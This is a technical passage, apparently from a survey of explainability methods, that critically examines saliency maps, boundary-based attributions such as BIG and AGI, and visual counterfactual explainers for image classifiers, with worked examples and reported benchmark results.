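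Gupta and Arora explain that the blank map is almost mathematically certain, because with random weights every label is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel. Among 1,000 labels, the explained class has the highest score at about one pixel in a thousand and the lowest at about another one in a thousand, and all the other pixels become zero. This would happen with random weights whether or not the trained network's map was correct. The blank map therefore guarantees little about the trained network's map, and in the three-feature example the same rule deletes the feature that decides between A and B.

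Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test can even rank methods in the wrong order. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on it, yet clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a removal test that used blurred patches. Binder and colleagues give two main reasons:

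- **Noise scores well.** The usual measure of similarity between two maps depends on how strongly they vary together. Random noise is unrelated to any other map, so it has almost no similarity before and after randomisation and gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy, which helps them pass.
- **Randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact.** If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it. A faithful map has to leave that patch blank both times, so some similarity is correct. In networks such as ResNet, connections that skip layers also carry information past the randomised ones, and in a 34-layer ResNet the logits before and after randomising one layer remained clearly correlated.

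Walter and colleagues knew of this criticism, so they compared each method only with its own VAR version. VAR lowered the similarity for all five methods, most for guided backpropagation and gradient times input. But this comparison does not avoid the problem, because randomising the last layer's weights changes which class has the highest score at each pixel. That alone can change a VAR map substantially, even if the underlying maps barely change. A map that stays the same after full randomisation has a serious fault, but a map may also change for reasons unrelated to how accurately it explained the trained network.

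## Explanations computed at the nearest boundary point

Most of the maps described so far use the gradient at the image, which may differ from the gradient at the decision boundary, where the label changes. Wang and colleagues therefore search for the nearest boundary point and compute the map at that point, or along the line from it to the image. They argue for this approach first in linear classifiers and then in ReLU networks.

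### The normal vector

A linear classifier with two classes gives one label when w·x + b is positive and the other when it is negative. Its boundary is flat, and the weight vector w is normal (perpendicular) to it. Wang and colleagues argue that this normal vector is the only faithful explanation of such a classifier. Other directions may also raise the score, but each combines a part along the normal with a part parallel to the boundary, and the parallel part never affects the decision. The common gradient methods meet this standard because the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over many noisy copies of the image) and the averaged gradient used in Integrated Gradients all point along w.

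With more than two classes, the boundary between each pair of classes has its own normal. In the three-feature example, the normal is (0, 1, −1) for the boundary between A and B, and (3, −2, 0) for the boundary between A and C. The gradient of A's logit, (3, 1, 0), is normal to neither boundary. The argument therefore supports using the gradient of a margin, but not the gradient of a single score unless that score is itself the difference between two classes' scores.

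A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of many flat pieces with different normals, and the gradient at the image may not be normal to any of them. Wang and colleagues think this happens often, because attacks that recompute the gradient after every step usually beat single-step attacks. Recomputing would help little if the first gradient already pointed straight at the nearest boundary.

### When the gradient at the image is close to the normal

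Write g(x) for the gradient at the image x, x′ for the nearest boundary point and n for the normal there. Suppose that, within a distance δ of the image, the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved:

‖g(x″) − g(x)‖ ≤ λ ‖x″ − x‖ whenever ‖x″ − x‖ ≤ δ

Proposition 1 of Wang and colleagues is that, if x′ lies within this distance, then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ ‖x − x′‖

The gradient at the image is a good substitute for the normal if the boundary is near and the gradient changes slowly. Wang and colleagues set n equal to g(x′), so replacing x″ with x′ in the assumption proves the result.

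That step relies on an unstated condition. The vector g(x′) is normal to the boundary only if g is the gradient of the margin between the two classes that tie at x′, and in that case the proposition is correct. If g is the gradient of one class's logit, the inequality still limits how much that gradient changes, but n may not be normal to the boundary.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, for a one-layer network, averaging over noisy inputs shrinks the difference between the two gradients roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of noise. They find the same trend in ResNet-50 on 500 images, with 50 noisy copies of each. They therefore recommend SmoothGrad when a boundary search would take too long.

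### BSM and BIG

The two methods they propose are the Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) and the Boundary-based Integrated Gradient (BIG). Since exact search is impractical for large networks, both begin with an approximate one:

1. Run several adversarial attacks on the image. PGD takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed distance of the image, and Wang and colleagues run it with several distance limits. CW looks for a small change and a new label at the same time. AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
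2. Keep the closest adversarial example that any attack found, and call it x′.
3. For BSM, compute the gradient of the original class's logit at x′.
4. For BIG, apply Integrated Gradients to that logit with x′ as the baseline, using 20 points on the straight line from x′ to x.

BIG incorporates more than one piece of the boundary because the line usually passes through several linear regions. Each region contributes its gradient in proportion to the length of the line inside it.

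The definitions require the nearest boundary point, but the search does not always find it. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it found an adversarial example for only 72.1 per cent of the images. For the other 27.9 per cent, the procedure returns the last point that PGD reached, which has the same label as the image, so these "boundary" maps start from a point that has not crossed a boundary. The average distance was 0.55, about a third of one step out of 255 if spread evenly over all values. Using several attacks helped on CIFAR-10, where CW cut the average distance from 0.41 to 0.12, but made almost no difference for the ordinary ImageNet network.

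A boundary baseline solves one problem with Integrated Gradients. A black baseline gives black pixels no attribution, whereas x′ can differ slightly from the image at every pixel, so black pixels can receive attribution too. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that the network labelled "Labrador retriever". Integrated Gradients gave conflicting maps with black and white baselines, while BIG mainly marked the black dog. Removing the black dog from the picture changed the label to "English foxhound", while removing the white dog left it unchanged. This is direct evidence that BIG was right, but only for one image.

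The map still depends on how the user chooses to measure distance. In the three-feature example, we can attribute A's margin of 2 over C along the line from the nearest boundary point. If nearest is defined by Euclidean distance, feature 1 receives 1.38 and feature 2 receives 0.62. If it is defined by the largest change to any single feature, they receive 1.2 and 0.8. The networks of Paiton and colleagues also had many boundary points at nearly the same distance, and each would be a slightly different baseline.

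### One class score or the difference between two

The last calculation used a margin, but BSM and BIG as defined use only the original class's logit. The nearest boundary in the three-feature example separates A from C, and the two choices give different explanations there:

| Map | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSM, from A's logit | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| Gradient of A's margin over C | 3 | −2 | 0 | |
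| BIG, from A's logit | 1.38 | −0.31 | 0 | 1.08 |
| BIG, from A's margin over C | 1.38 | 0.62 | 0 | 2 |

BSM returns the plain gradient of A's logit, because the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere. It gives feature 2 a positive score for A, even though increasing feature 2 moves the input towards C. The gradient of the margin has the correct sign for feature 2 and is normal to the boundary.

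The signs in the BIG rows instead show how the difference between the image and the boundary point affects the output. The shortest route to C raises feature 2 by 0.31. This adds 0.31 to A's logit but 0.92 to C's, so A's lead falls by 0.62. The logit version includes only the rise in A's logit, so it gives feature 2 the wrong sign. In the margin version, completeness also makes the values add up to the margin at the image, because the margin is zero at the boundary.

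In extreme cases, the label can change while the original class's score rises. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, give an example in which the scores of three classes change from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The label changes from the third class to the second, although the third class's score rises by 0.05. A BIG map of the third class's score would add up to −0.05, as if the image's features counted against the class originally predicted. Zhu and colleagues use softmax probabilities instead, and the third class's probability falls from 0.356 to 0.338. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG2*, also report that the gradient of the counterfactual output significantly affects the attribution.

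Using probabilities nearly fixes BSM when only two classes have substantial probability. At a tie between them, each has a probability of about one half, so the gradient of either probability is about plus or minus a quarter of the gradient of the margin. If a third class also has substantial probability, the gradient of the margin is the safer choice.

### Paths towards other classes

Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, introduced, replaces the nearest boundary with paths to many competitors. They reason that all the class probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of the winner's probability is minus the sum of the other classes' gradients. Explaining why the network chose a class is then the same as explaining why it rejected all the others. This holds for probabilities but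 not for logits, whose sum can change. AGI works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of other classes, 20 in the ImageNet experiments.
2. For each sampled class, start at the image and repeatedly change the pixels by the sign of the gradient that raises that class's probability.
3. At every step, multiply the gradient of the original class's probability by the change in each pixel, and add up the resulting losses.
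4. Stop when the sampled class has the highest score or after a maximum number of steps, then add the maps for all the sampled classes.

Random sampling is poorly suited to explaining a close decision, because a sample of 20 classes out of 999 has only about a 2 per cent chance of including the runner-up. Pan and colleagues argue that sampling loses little because rejecting one class involves much the same evidence as rejecting another. But one of their examples shows that the competitor can matter. The map for a koala highlighted only the animal when the competitor was "toilet tissue", but also highlighted the tree trunk when it was "polecat". They suggest that this is because polecats don't live in trees, which is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the trunk.

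Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) add in *AttEXplore* that a path towards a chosen class may cross several other boundaries first. The map then includes gradients from parts of the input space where the network has already changed its decision.

Pan and colleagues justify the curved path by claiming that steepest ascent in the pixels traces a straight line in the network's last feature layer, which is not true in general. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and w is the class's weight vector, a small step along the pixel gradient moves the features along JJᵀw rather than along w. These two directions agree only for special combinations of J and w, and taking the sign of the gradient changes the path again. The path may still be useful, but it is not the shortest one in feature space.

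*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGMA, a newer method that lowers the original class's probability without specifying a competing class. At each step, SIGMA adds a random pattern of positive and negative changes to one copy of the image, subtracts it from another, and compares the original class's probability for the two copies. It uses the difference to choose a step that should lower the probability, and stops when the probability falls below 1 per cent. Because the steps are random, different runs can end at different classes. From a picture of a goldfish, the paths ended at images that the network labelled as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead.

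Write gₖ for the gradient map at step k and fₖ for the probability after that step. The SIGMA map is

Σₖ gₖ × (fₖ₋₁ − fₖ) / (sum of all values in gₖ)

Each step's map therefore adds up to the fall in probability at that step, so gradients from stretches where the probability barely changes get little weight. But the total is correct by construction, whatever the gradients are, so it is not evidence that the attribution falls on the right pixels. A gradient map also usually contains both positive and negative values, and if they nearly cancel, dividing by their sum can greatly enlarge the map's values or reverse all their signs.

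The results for SIGMA are mixed. In Henry and colleagues' version of the insertion test, SIGMA scored 0.60 and Integrated Gradients 0.53 on ResNet-50, but on a vision transformer SIGMA scored 0.75 and Integrated Gradients 0.76. On lung scans, the brightest point of the SIGMA map fell inside the region that radiologists had marked in 58 per cent of cases, compared with 94 per cent for Integrated Gradients. Henry and colleagues did not compare SIGMA with BIG or AGI, so it is unknown whether SIGMA improves on a direct boundary search.

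### Localisation on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues tested BSM and BIG on 1,500 correctly classified images from ten ImageNet classes, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. People had drawn a box around the object in each image. The first column below gives the intersection of the box and the pixels with positive attribution, divided by their union. The second gives the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. The third gives the positive attribution inside the box divided by the total absolute attribution there.

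| Method | Overlap, ordinary network | Share in box, ordinary network | Positive share, ordinary network | Share in box, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| BSM | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| AGI | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| BIG | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

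BSM does no better than the plain gradient on any of these measures. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single boundary is not enough to capture the relevant features. That may be right, but the experiment does not show that the true normal between two classes would do equally badly, because BSM used the gradient of one logit instead and the search failed on many images.

BIG's overlap of 0.38 is not clear evidence of improvement, because the measure gives higher scores to maps with many positive pixels, wherever those pixels are. Suppose the box covers half the image. A map with random signs then scores 0.33, the same as the plain gradient, and a random map with 61 per cent positive pixels scores 0.38, the same as BIG. A map with positive values everywhere scores 0.50. BIG tends to produce positive values by design. An attack changes each pixel in the direction that should lower the class's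 score, so the difference between the original and attacked pixel, multiplied by the gradient, is usually positive. In a linear classifier, the margin version of BIG never gives a negative value. The third column is consistent with this explanation, and Wang and colleagues suggest that BIG's high positive share may come partly from its choice of baseline.

The share of positive attribution inside the box is harder to inflate in this way. On the ordinary network, BIG beats the plain gradient by 0.07, but SmoothGrad, which requires no search, does slightly better than BIG. BIG's clearest advantage is on the adversarially trained network, where it scores 0.74 and the next best method in the table scores 0.65.

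Like other localisation scores, these are evidence of plausibility. Wang and colleagues defend using boxes by saying that they want to know whether the network associates relevant features with the label, and that other metrics mainly check whether a method distributes the output score correctly. They acknowledge that some boxes miss relevant objects and others are too large. Their defence doesn't settle whether BIG is faithful, because a network may rely on something outside the box, like the logo in the heron example.

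Results are less consistent on tests that change the image. In *MFABA*, Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on an insertion test (higher scores are better) and a deletion test, which removes a map's highest-ranked pixels (lower scores are better). Pan and colleagues ran the same kinds of test with AGI.

| Source and network | Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Plain gradient | 0.144 | 0.039 |
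| | Integrated Gradients | 0.147 | 0.030 |
| | BIG | 0.291 | 0.049 |
| | AGI | 0.370 | 0.038 |
| Pan and colleagues, Inception-v3 | Plain gradient | 0.537 | 0.036 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.294 | 0.032 |
| | AGI | 0.561 | 0.048 |

BIG scores much better than both older methods on insertion but worse than both on deletion. AGI shows the same pattern in a test by Pan and colleagues, who give deletion less weight because, at such low scores, removing a few pixels may create an adversarial example. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves insertion as the main evidence, and insertion favours maps that restore a connected object. The scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues tested the plain gradient on Inception-v3 too, and their insertion score of 0.279 was about half that of Pan and colleagues.

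Boundary methods are also slow. Zhu and colleagues processed 6.8 ImageNet images per second with Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, but only 0.37 with BIG and 0.28 with AGI. Their method reached 52 by reusing the gradients from a short attack as the attribution map, so searching for the boundary need not be slow.

### The effect of adversarial training

The plain gradient and the boundary gradient become much more alike after adversarial training. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that the difference between the two had an average length of 8.48 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.41 for a network trained against changes of Euclidean length up to 3. Training against a maximum change per pixel value had a smaller effect, with a difference of 2.25 for a limit of 4/255 and 1.61 for a limit of 8/255. They conclude that maps of adversarially trained networks look clearer because the gradients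 capture nearby boundaries better.

This measure shrinks when the two vectors point in more similar directions, but also when both get shorter. Multiplying all the output weights by ten would leave every decision unchanged and make the difference between the vectors ten times larger. Adversarial training probably shortens the gradients. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that such training tends to shrink the weights of weak features.

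The boundary distances allow a rough estimate of this effect. They averaged 0.55 for the ordinary network and 2.62 for the one trained against Euclidean changes. With equal margins, the second network's slope would be about a fifth as steep, because its boundary is nearly five times as far away. Shorter gradients alone would then reduce the gap from 8.48 to about 1.8. Smaller margins would reduce it further, so the gradients' alignment may have improved much less than the twentyfold fall suggests. Measuring the angle between the two gradients would separate the effect of alignment from that of length.

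Proposition 1 does not predict the whole fall either. It bounds the gap by λ times the boundary distance, which adversarial training increases, so the bound tightens only if λ falls by a larger factor than the distance grows.

Wang and colleagues also compared images within the ordinary network and found that more of the plain gradient's positive attribution fell inside the box when the gradient was closer to the BSM map (correlation 0.46). But this comparison also used the unscaled gap, so an image with small gradients counted as well aligned regardless of their directions.

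Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. Adversarial training made the gradient maps sparser, so fewer pixels held most of the attribution. On CIFAR-10, the sparsity index, which is 0 for a uniform map and close to 1 if one pixel dominates, rose from 0.49 to 0.68. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the image. But they became less stable relative to the network's output. The instability score rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10.

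That score divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, for altered images that keep their label. Suppose noise changes the map by 10 per cent in both networks but moves the logits by 1 in the ordinary network and by 0.5 in the robust one. The robust network's score is then twice as high, although its maps are just as steady. Sparse maps also contain many values near zero, where small changes count as large relative changes. Part of the reported instability may therefore come from the steadier logits and sparser maps that adversarial training is supposed to produce.

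Bhusal and colleagues reduced the instability by slightly blurring the network's early feature maps during adversarial training. The score on Fashion-MNIST fell from 13.12 to 11.77, still above the ordinary network's 11.03.

In the same study, 65 graduate students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether gradient maps gave enough information to understand the network's decision. The average rating rose from 2.08 for ordinary networks to 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. On the same two datasets, scores on a removal test hardly changed, going from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. The students found the maps much more informative after adversarial training, but there was little sign that the maps had become more faithful.

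Adversarial training also produces a different classifier. Wang and colleagues suggest that after such training, methods that need less computation, such as Integrated Gradients, give nearly the same maps. But those maps explain the new network, which may be less accurate than the original. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiment on the ten ImageNet classes, the adversarially trained network classified 70.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 96.3 per cent for the ordinary one.

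### What is unusual about the image

The normal of a linear classifier's boundary is the same for every image. It shows which features the classifier is sensitive to, but not which of them are unusual in a particular image. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this objection with a classifier that predicts whether a student will pass a language test from earlier reading and writing scores. One student predicted to fail writes as well as the average passing student but reads badly. Writing has the larger weight, so the normal points mainly towards writing, even though poor reading sets this student apart from those who pass.

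Suppose the margin for passing is 2 × writing + reading − 180. A student with 70 in writing and 30 in reading has a margin of −10. The nearest boundary point is 74 in writing and 32 in reading, and the extra writing points close 8 of the 10 missing points. A typical passing student with 70 in both has a margin of 30, and the 40-point difference between the two students' margins comes entirely from reading. So writing contributes most to the smallest total change that would alter the prediction, but it doesn't explain how this student differs from those who pass.

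DiffCAM looks for the second kind of difference in the network's last feature layer. It compares the image with a reference group, such as the training images of another class, and computes a weight for each feature map:

weights = S⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z contains the image's average value for each feature map, μ is the mean of z over the reference group, and S measures how the group's values vary together. A feature gets a large weight if the image differs from the group in a way that the group's members hardly differ from each other. DiffCAM then uses these weights to sum the feature maps, as Grad-CAM does with weights from gradients.

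The formula leaves out the weights that turn features into logits, so a feature can dominate the map even if the last layer gives it no weight. This independence from the prediction is a weakness for explaining a decision, although Li and colleagues present it as an advantage because it lets DiffCAM work on networks with no class scores. In their removal test, DiffCAM was only competitive with existing methods, and its localisation scores on ImageNet were about the same as LayerCAM's. It had a clearer lead in finding signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, where it scored 0.492 and Grad-CAM 0.467, but that test also measured agreement with boxes people had drawn.

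Integrated Gradients can meet the objection without discarding the classifier's weights. Applied to the margin, with a typical passing student as the baseline, it assigns the whole 40-point difference to reading and nothing to writing. If the classifier gave reading no weight, the method would assign it nothing, however unusual the score was. A suitable baseline is harder to find for images, because the pixel average of many photographs is a blur that resembles none of them. Points near the boundary are probably also unlike anything the network learned from, because, as *AttEXplore* notes, training images generally lie far from it.

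## Explanations that alter the image until the decision changes

BIG uses a nearby boundary point as the baseline for an attribution map. Counterfactual methods instead show the user an altered image from just beyond the boundary, so they can see what changed. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) formulates the task as finding the image closest to the original among all images that look realistic and receive a different label. Without the realism requirement, the result is usually an adversarial example.

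This happens because spreading a change over many pixels makes it shorter. In the earlier linear classifier with 150,528 pixel values, shifting every value by 0.0066 erased a margin of 10, and that change has a Euclidean length of only 2.6. If only a patch of 20 by 20 pixels can change, about the size of a bird's head, each of its 1,200 values must shift by 0.83, nearly the full range from black to white. The length is then 29. A search for the shortest change will therefore never produce the patch, although of the two changes it is the only one a person could see. In a real network the slopes also vary in sign from pixel to pixel, so the shortest change looks like noise.

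*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) gives an example in which the goal is to alter an image of a handwritten 9 until the classifier labels it a 7. A method that only minimized the distance from the original image produced one almost indistinguishable from it. A counterfactual method has to restrict which changes the search may make in order to produce a readable image.

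### Swapping features between two photographs

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues alter an image using only features from another photograph. For example, they take one image that the network labels "crested auklet" and a second that it labels "red-faced cormorant". In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer represents each image as a 7-by-7 grid of cells. The search tries replacing each cell of the first image with each cell of the second, which makes 2,401 combinations, and keeps the swap that most raises the cormorant's log-probability. It repeats this until the label changes. On photographs of 200 bird species, changing the label took an average of 7.4 swaps when the competitor was a random species and 5.3 when it was a similar one.

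Goyal and colleagues call the result faithful by design because they use no model other than the classifier. This holds for the layers above the swap. But the label changes for a grid of features that perhaps no photograph would produce, and the pasted picture shown to the reader only illustrates that grid. In one case, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) ruled out such swaps by requiring both regions to show the same body part. This makes the explanations easier to read, but if a classifier did treat legs as a substitute for a head, the requirement would hide that.

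### Reflecting the features across the boundary

Mirror-CFE, which Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, introduced, chooses the change in the classifier's last layer, where the boundary between two classes is flat. It works as follows:

1. Run the image through the classifier and keep the feature vector z that enters the last layer.
2. Find the hyperplane on which the source class s and the target class t tie. It is perpendicular to w = w(t) − w(s).
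3. Reflect z across this hyperplane, as if it were a mirror.
4. Take points on the straight line from z to its reflection, numbered by k from 0 to 1. The boundary should lie at k = 0.5 and the reflection at k = 1.
5. Turn each point into an image with a trained decoder. The images form an animation from the original to the counterfactual.

Write m for the target's logit minus the source's, which is negative as long as the source wins. The printed formula for the points on the line is

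z(k) = z − 2k m w / ‖w‖

This contains an error. The target's lead at z(k) is m(1 − 2k‖w‖), so the boundary lies at k = 1/(2‖w‖), which is 0.5 only if w happens to have length 1. Dividing by ‖w‖ once more corrects it:

z(k) = z − 2k m w / ‖w‖²

The target's lead is then m(1 − 2k), which is zero at k = 0.5 and −m at k = 1. We can check this by treating the inputs of the three-feature classifier as last-layer features. For source A and target C, w is (−3, 2, 0), its length is 3.61 and m is −2.

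| k | C's lead, printed formula | C's lead, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.139 | 0 | −1.45 |
| 0.5 | 5.21 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.42 | 2 |

At k = 1 the printed formula also gives feature 1 a value of −1.33, but a ReLU cannot output negative values. If w were shorter than 0.5, the printed formula would never reach the boundary. Chowdhury and colleagues describe k = 0.5 as the boundary throughout, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in their experiments, but anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to correct it.

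With more than two classes, reflection reverses the margin between s and t but also changes the other logits. In the example, B falls from 7 to 4.23, and in another case a third class might overtake both s and t. For such classifiers, Chowdhury and colleagues start from the reflection and search numerically for features that swap the two logits and leave the others unchanged.

### From features back to pixels

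The choice of feature vector depends only on the classifier, but the decoding step also depends on other components. The vector z holds the average of each feature over all positions in the image, so it records how strongly a feature is present but not where. Mirror-CFE adds the same shift at every position, but infinitely many other arrangements have the same average and so produce the same output from the last layer. The decoder and a mask therefore determine where the visible change appears. The mask confines edits to the regions that class activation maps highlight for the two classes.

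Several losses train the decoder to produce images that look real, that the classifier maps back to the intended features, and that receive the intended probabilities. Chowdhury and colleagues first added a penalty on the distance from the original image, but the decoder then produced adversarial examples. They replaced the penalty with a "triangulation" loss. Under this loss, if the chosen features are twice as far from a real target image's features as from the original's, the decoded image should also be twice as far from that target image as from the original, within a tolerance of 20 per cent.

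The tests covered digits, clothing, blood cells and faces. The table gives the results for clothing (Fashion-MNIST). FID measures how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The last column gives the results of repeating the flip test after a blur meant to destroy adversarial noise.

| Method | Average pixel change | FID | Share that reach the target class | Share after blurring |
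|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (a plain adversarial attack) | 0.34 | 10.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| REVISE | 0.14 | 5.65 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| ExpGAN | 0.33 | 14.72 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| C3LT | 0.32 | 11.55 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Mirror-CFE, first image to flip | 0.12 | 2.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, full reflection | 0.25 | 4.40 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Mirror-CFE nearly always changes the classifier's decision with small changes to the image. On faces, where the task was to open or close the mouth, it changed the decision for 94 per cent of the images. C3LT changed the decision for all of them, but it altered the pixels more than twice as much and often changed the person's identity.

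The blurring test is less convincing. On both datasets, 99 per cent of first-flip images pass it, yet Chowdhury and colleagues describe two of their three clothing examples at the first flip, and their blood cell example, as adversarial. The plain attack also passes 99 per cent of the time on blood cells. Blurring evidently leaves many adversarial changes intact, so a high score does not show that the visible part of a change caused the decision to change. By the full reflection, more of the visible pattern has changed, but the image is also well past the boundary.

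They also report a direct measure of faithfulness, the difference between the probability intended in feature space and the probability the classifier gives the decoded image. The difference averages 0.014 to 0.024, which confirms that the decoder does what it was trained to do. But an image with an invisible change could match the intended probability just as closely.

### Searching with a diffusion model

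The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), a 2025 method by Bender and colleagues, edits an image with a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise from images. At each step, SCE adds noise to the current image, removes it with the diffusion model, and passes the classifier's gradient back through the noise removal. This filters out much of the part of the gradient that would make the image less realistic. SCE then restores some regions to their original pixels to keep the edit confined, and stops when the classifier's label changes. To find a second counterfactual, it blocks the directions the first one used. SCE changed the label of a smiling face in two ways, by adding heavy make-up over the smile and by adding a dark outline around the face that left the smile untouched.

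Bender and colleagues take the gradient from a smoothed copy of the classifier because they found that realistic images can be adversarial too. A classifier's output has small local irregularities even among such images, and a search for the nearest image that flips the label will exploit them. To detect flips caused by these irregularities, they train another copy of the classifier from a different random start and check whether its label changes as well. The table compares SCE with three earlier diffusion methods on ResNet-18 classifiers. Each cell gives the percentage of images that flipped, then the percentage of those flips that the retrained copy shared.

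| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 99, 98 | 100, 91 | 100, 78 | 81, 93 |
| Blond hair | 51, 80 | 92, 64 | 75, 52 | 91, 98 |
| Smiling, with a misleading tag in the corner | 34, 56 | 89, 12 | 58, 15 | 94, 100 |
| Tumour tissue | 57, 29 | 93, 45 | 78, 60 | 53, 100 |

On tumour tissue, DiME flipped nearly every image, but more than half of its flips failed on a distilled copy of the classifier. A high flip rate therefore doesn't rule out adversarial changes, even when the generator is realistic. SCE's near-perfect scores need some discounting because SCE searches with one distilled copy and the test uses another. The test also doesn't quite measure faithfulness. If a change flips the classifier but not its copy, the classifier still depends on whatever changed, and a user may want to know about that quirk. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for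 Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the opposite problem, that a meaningless edit can score well if it transfers between the models.

Bender and colleagues obtained more persuasive evidence by using the images to repair classifiers. A simulated user with access to the right answers marked counterfactuals that had changed only an irrelevant feature, and they retrained the classifier with these corrections. On tumour tissue, where the training data tied each diagnosis to one hospital, retraining with SCE's images removed 22 per cent of the errors on balanced data. Retraining with FastDiME's images removed 16 per cent, and with DiME's it made the classifier slightly worse. Images unrelated to the classifier's faults would be unlikely to help.

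### What the generator adds

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that these methods explain one black box with another. The altered image may reflect the classifier's boundary, but also the generator's model of realistic images or an accident of the search.

The classifier that tells herons from storks by a photographer's logo shows how this can mislead. A generator trained on the same photographs has learned that storks have red beaks and no logo in the corner. To turn a heron into a stork, it recolours the beak, changes the plumage and removes the logo, because an image with only some of these changes would not resemble its training data. The classifier's label changes only because the logo is gone, but most viewers will look at the beak. A worse generator that just smudged the corner would have produced a less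 plausible but more faithful explanation. The better a generator models which features occur together, the more changes it will make that have no bearing on the classifier's decision.

In the extreme case, the method uses no classifier at all. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) learns what distinguishes two sets of medical images, such as those of patients and healthy people, and swaps only those factors. The paper presents independence from any classifier's biases as an advantage, which it may be for studying a disease. But a user who wants to understand a classifier also needs to see its biases.

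Kelly and colleagues use no generator. To change a scan's label from "healthy" to "tumour", they find the most similar scan that the classifier labels "tumour", and a small set of its pixels that is enough to produce that label. They then shift the values inside a rectangle of the healthy scan towards the values of those pixels, increasing the size of the shift and of the rectangle until the label changes. Under a strict limit on perceptual distance, this succeeded for 85 per cent of brain scans, a higher rate than for a diffusion method or a GAN (a generator trained to fool a second network). The GAN changed most labels, but its outputs resembled each other far more than the original scans did, which suggests that it had found one pattern that works on every scan.

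Kelly and colleagues accept that their images need not resemble real disease, because an auditor wants to find harmless-looking edits that produce a diagnosis. Leaving out the generator removes one outside influence, but the reference scan, the shape of the rectangle and the way of masking pixels still affect which change the search finds first.

### Checking the altered image

The usual reply to the generator objection is that the method feeds the altered image back to the classifier and keeps it only if the label changes. This check shows that all the changes together are enough to change the label, but not what any one of them contributed, and the misleading picture in the heron case passes it.

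Penalising the size of the change removes some of what the generator adds. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *FiRe* on a task of adding or removing smiles. A basic version of their diffusion-style method flipped the classifier's decision on 90 per cent of the faces, but its edits spread to hair and background, and an average of 2.98 facial attributes changed. The full method limits edits with a mask and stops as soon as the classifier is sufficiently confident. It flipped 99.9 per cent and changed an average of 1.22 attributes, or 1.42 without early stopping. But the mask comes from the gradient of the target's logit, so the edits gather around the mouth partly because the mask blocks them elsewhere, and any errors in the gradient map carry over to the edits.

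A size penalty also pushes the search back towards noise. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) reports that, for a classifier of men and women, small changes with a strong effect on the output were generally implausible. The size of a change in pixels is a poor guide to its importance. A penalty would favour the small logo edit over the large plumage edit, which is correct in this case, but it would do the same if the classifier relied on plumage and the logo were irrelevant.

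Undoing the changes one region at a time addresses the objection more directly. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) tests regions by copying them between the original and the altered image, which avoids the blank patches of an ordinary removal test. What the tester records matters here as well. Suppose a generator changes the three-feature input from (2, 2, 1) to (1, 3.5, 1.5):

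| Input | Logit of A | Logit of C | C's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Altered | 6.5 | 10.5 | 4 |
| Altered, feature 1 restored | 9.5 | 10.5 | 1 |
| Altered, feature 2 restored | 5 | 6 | 1 |
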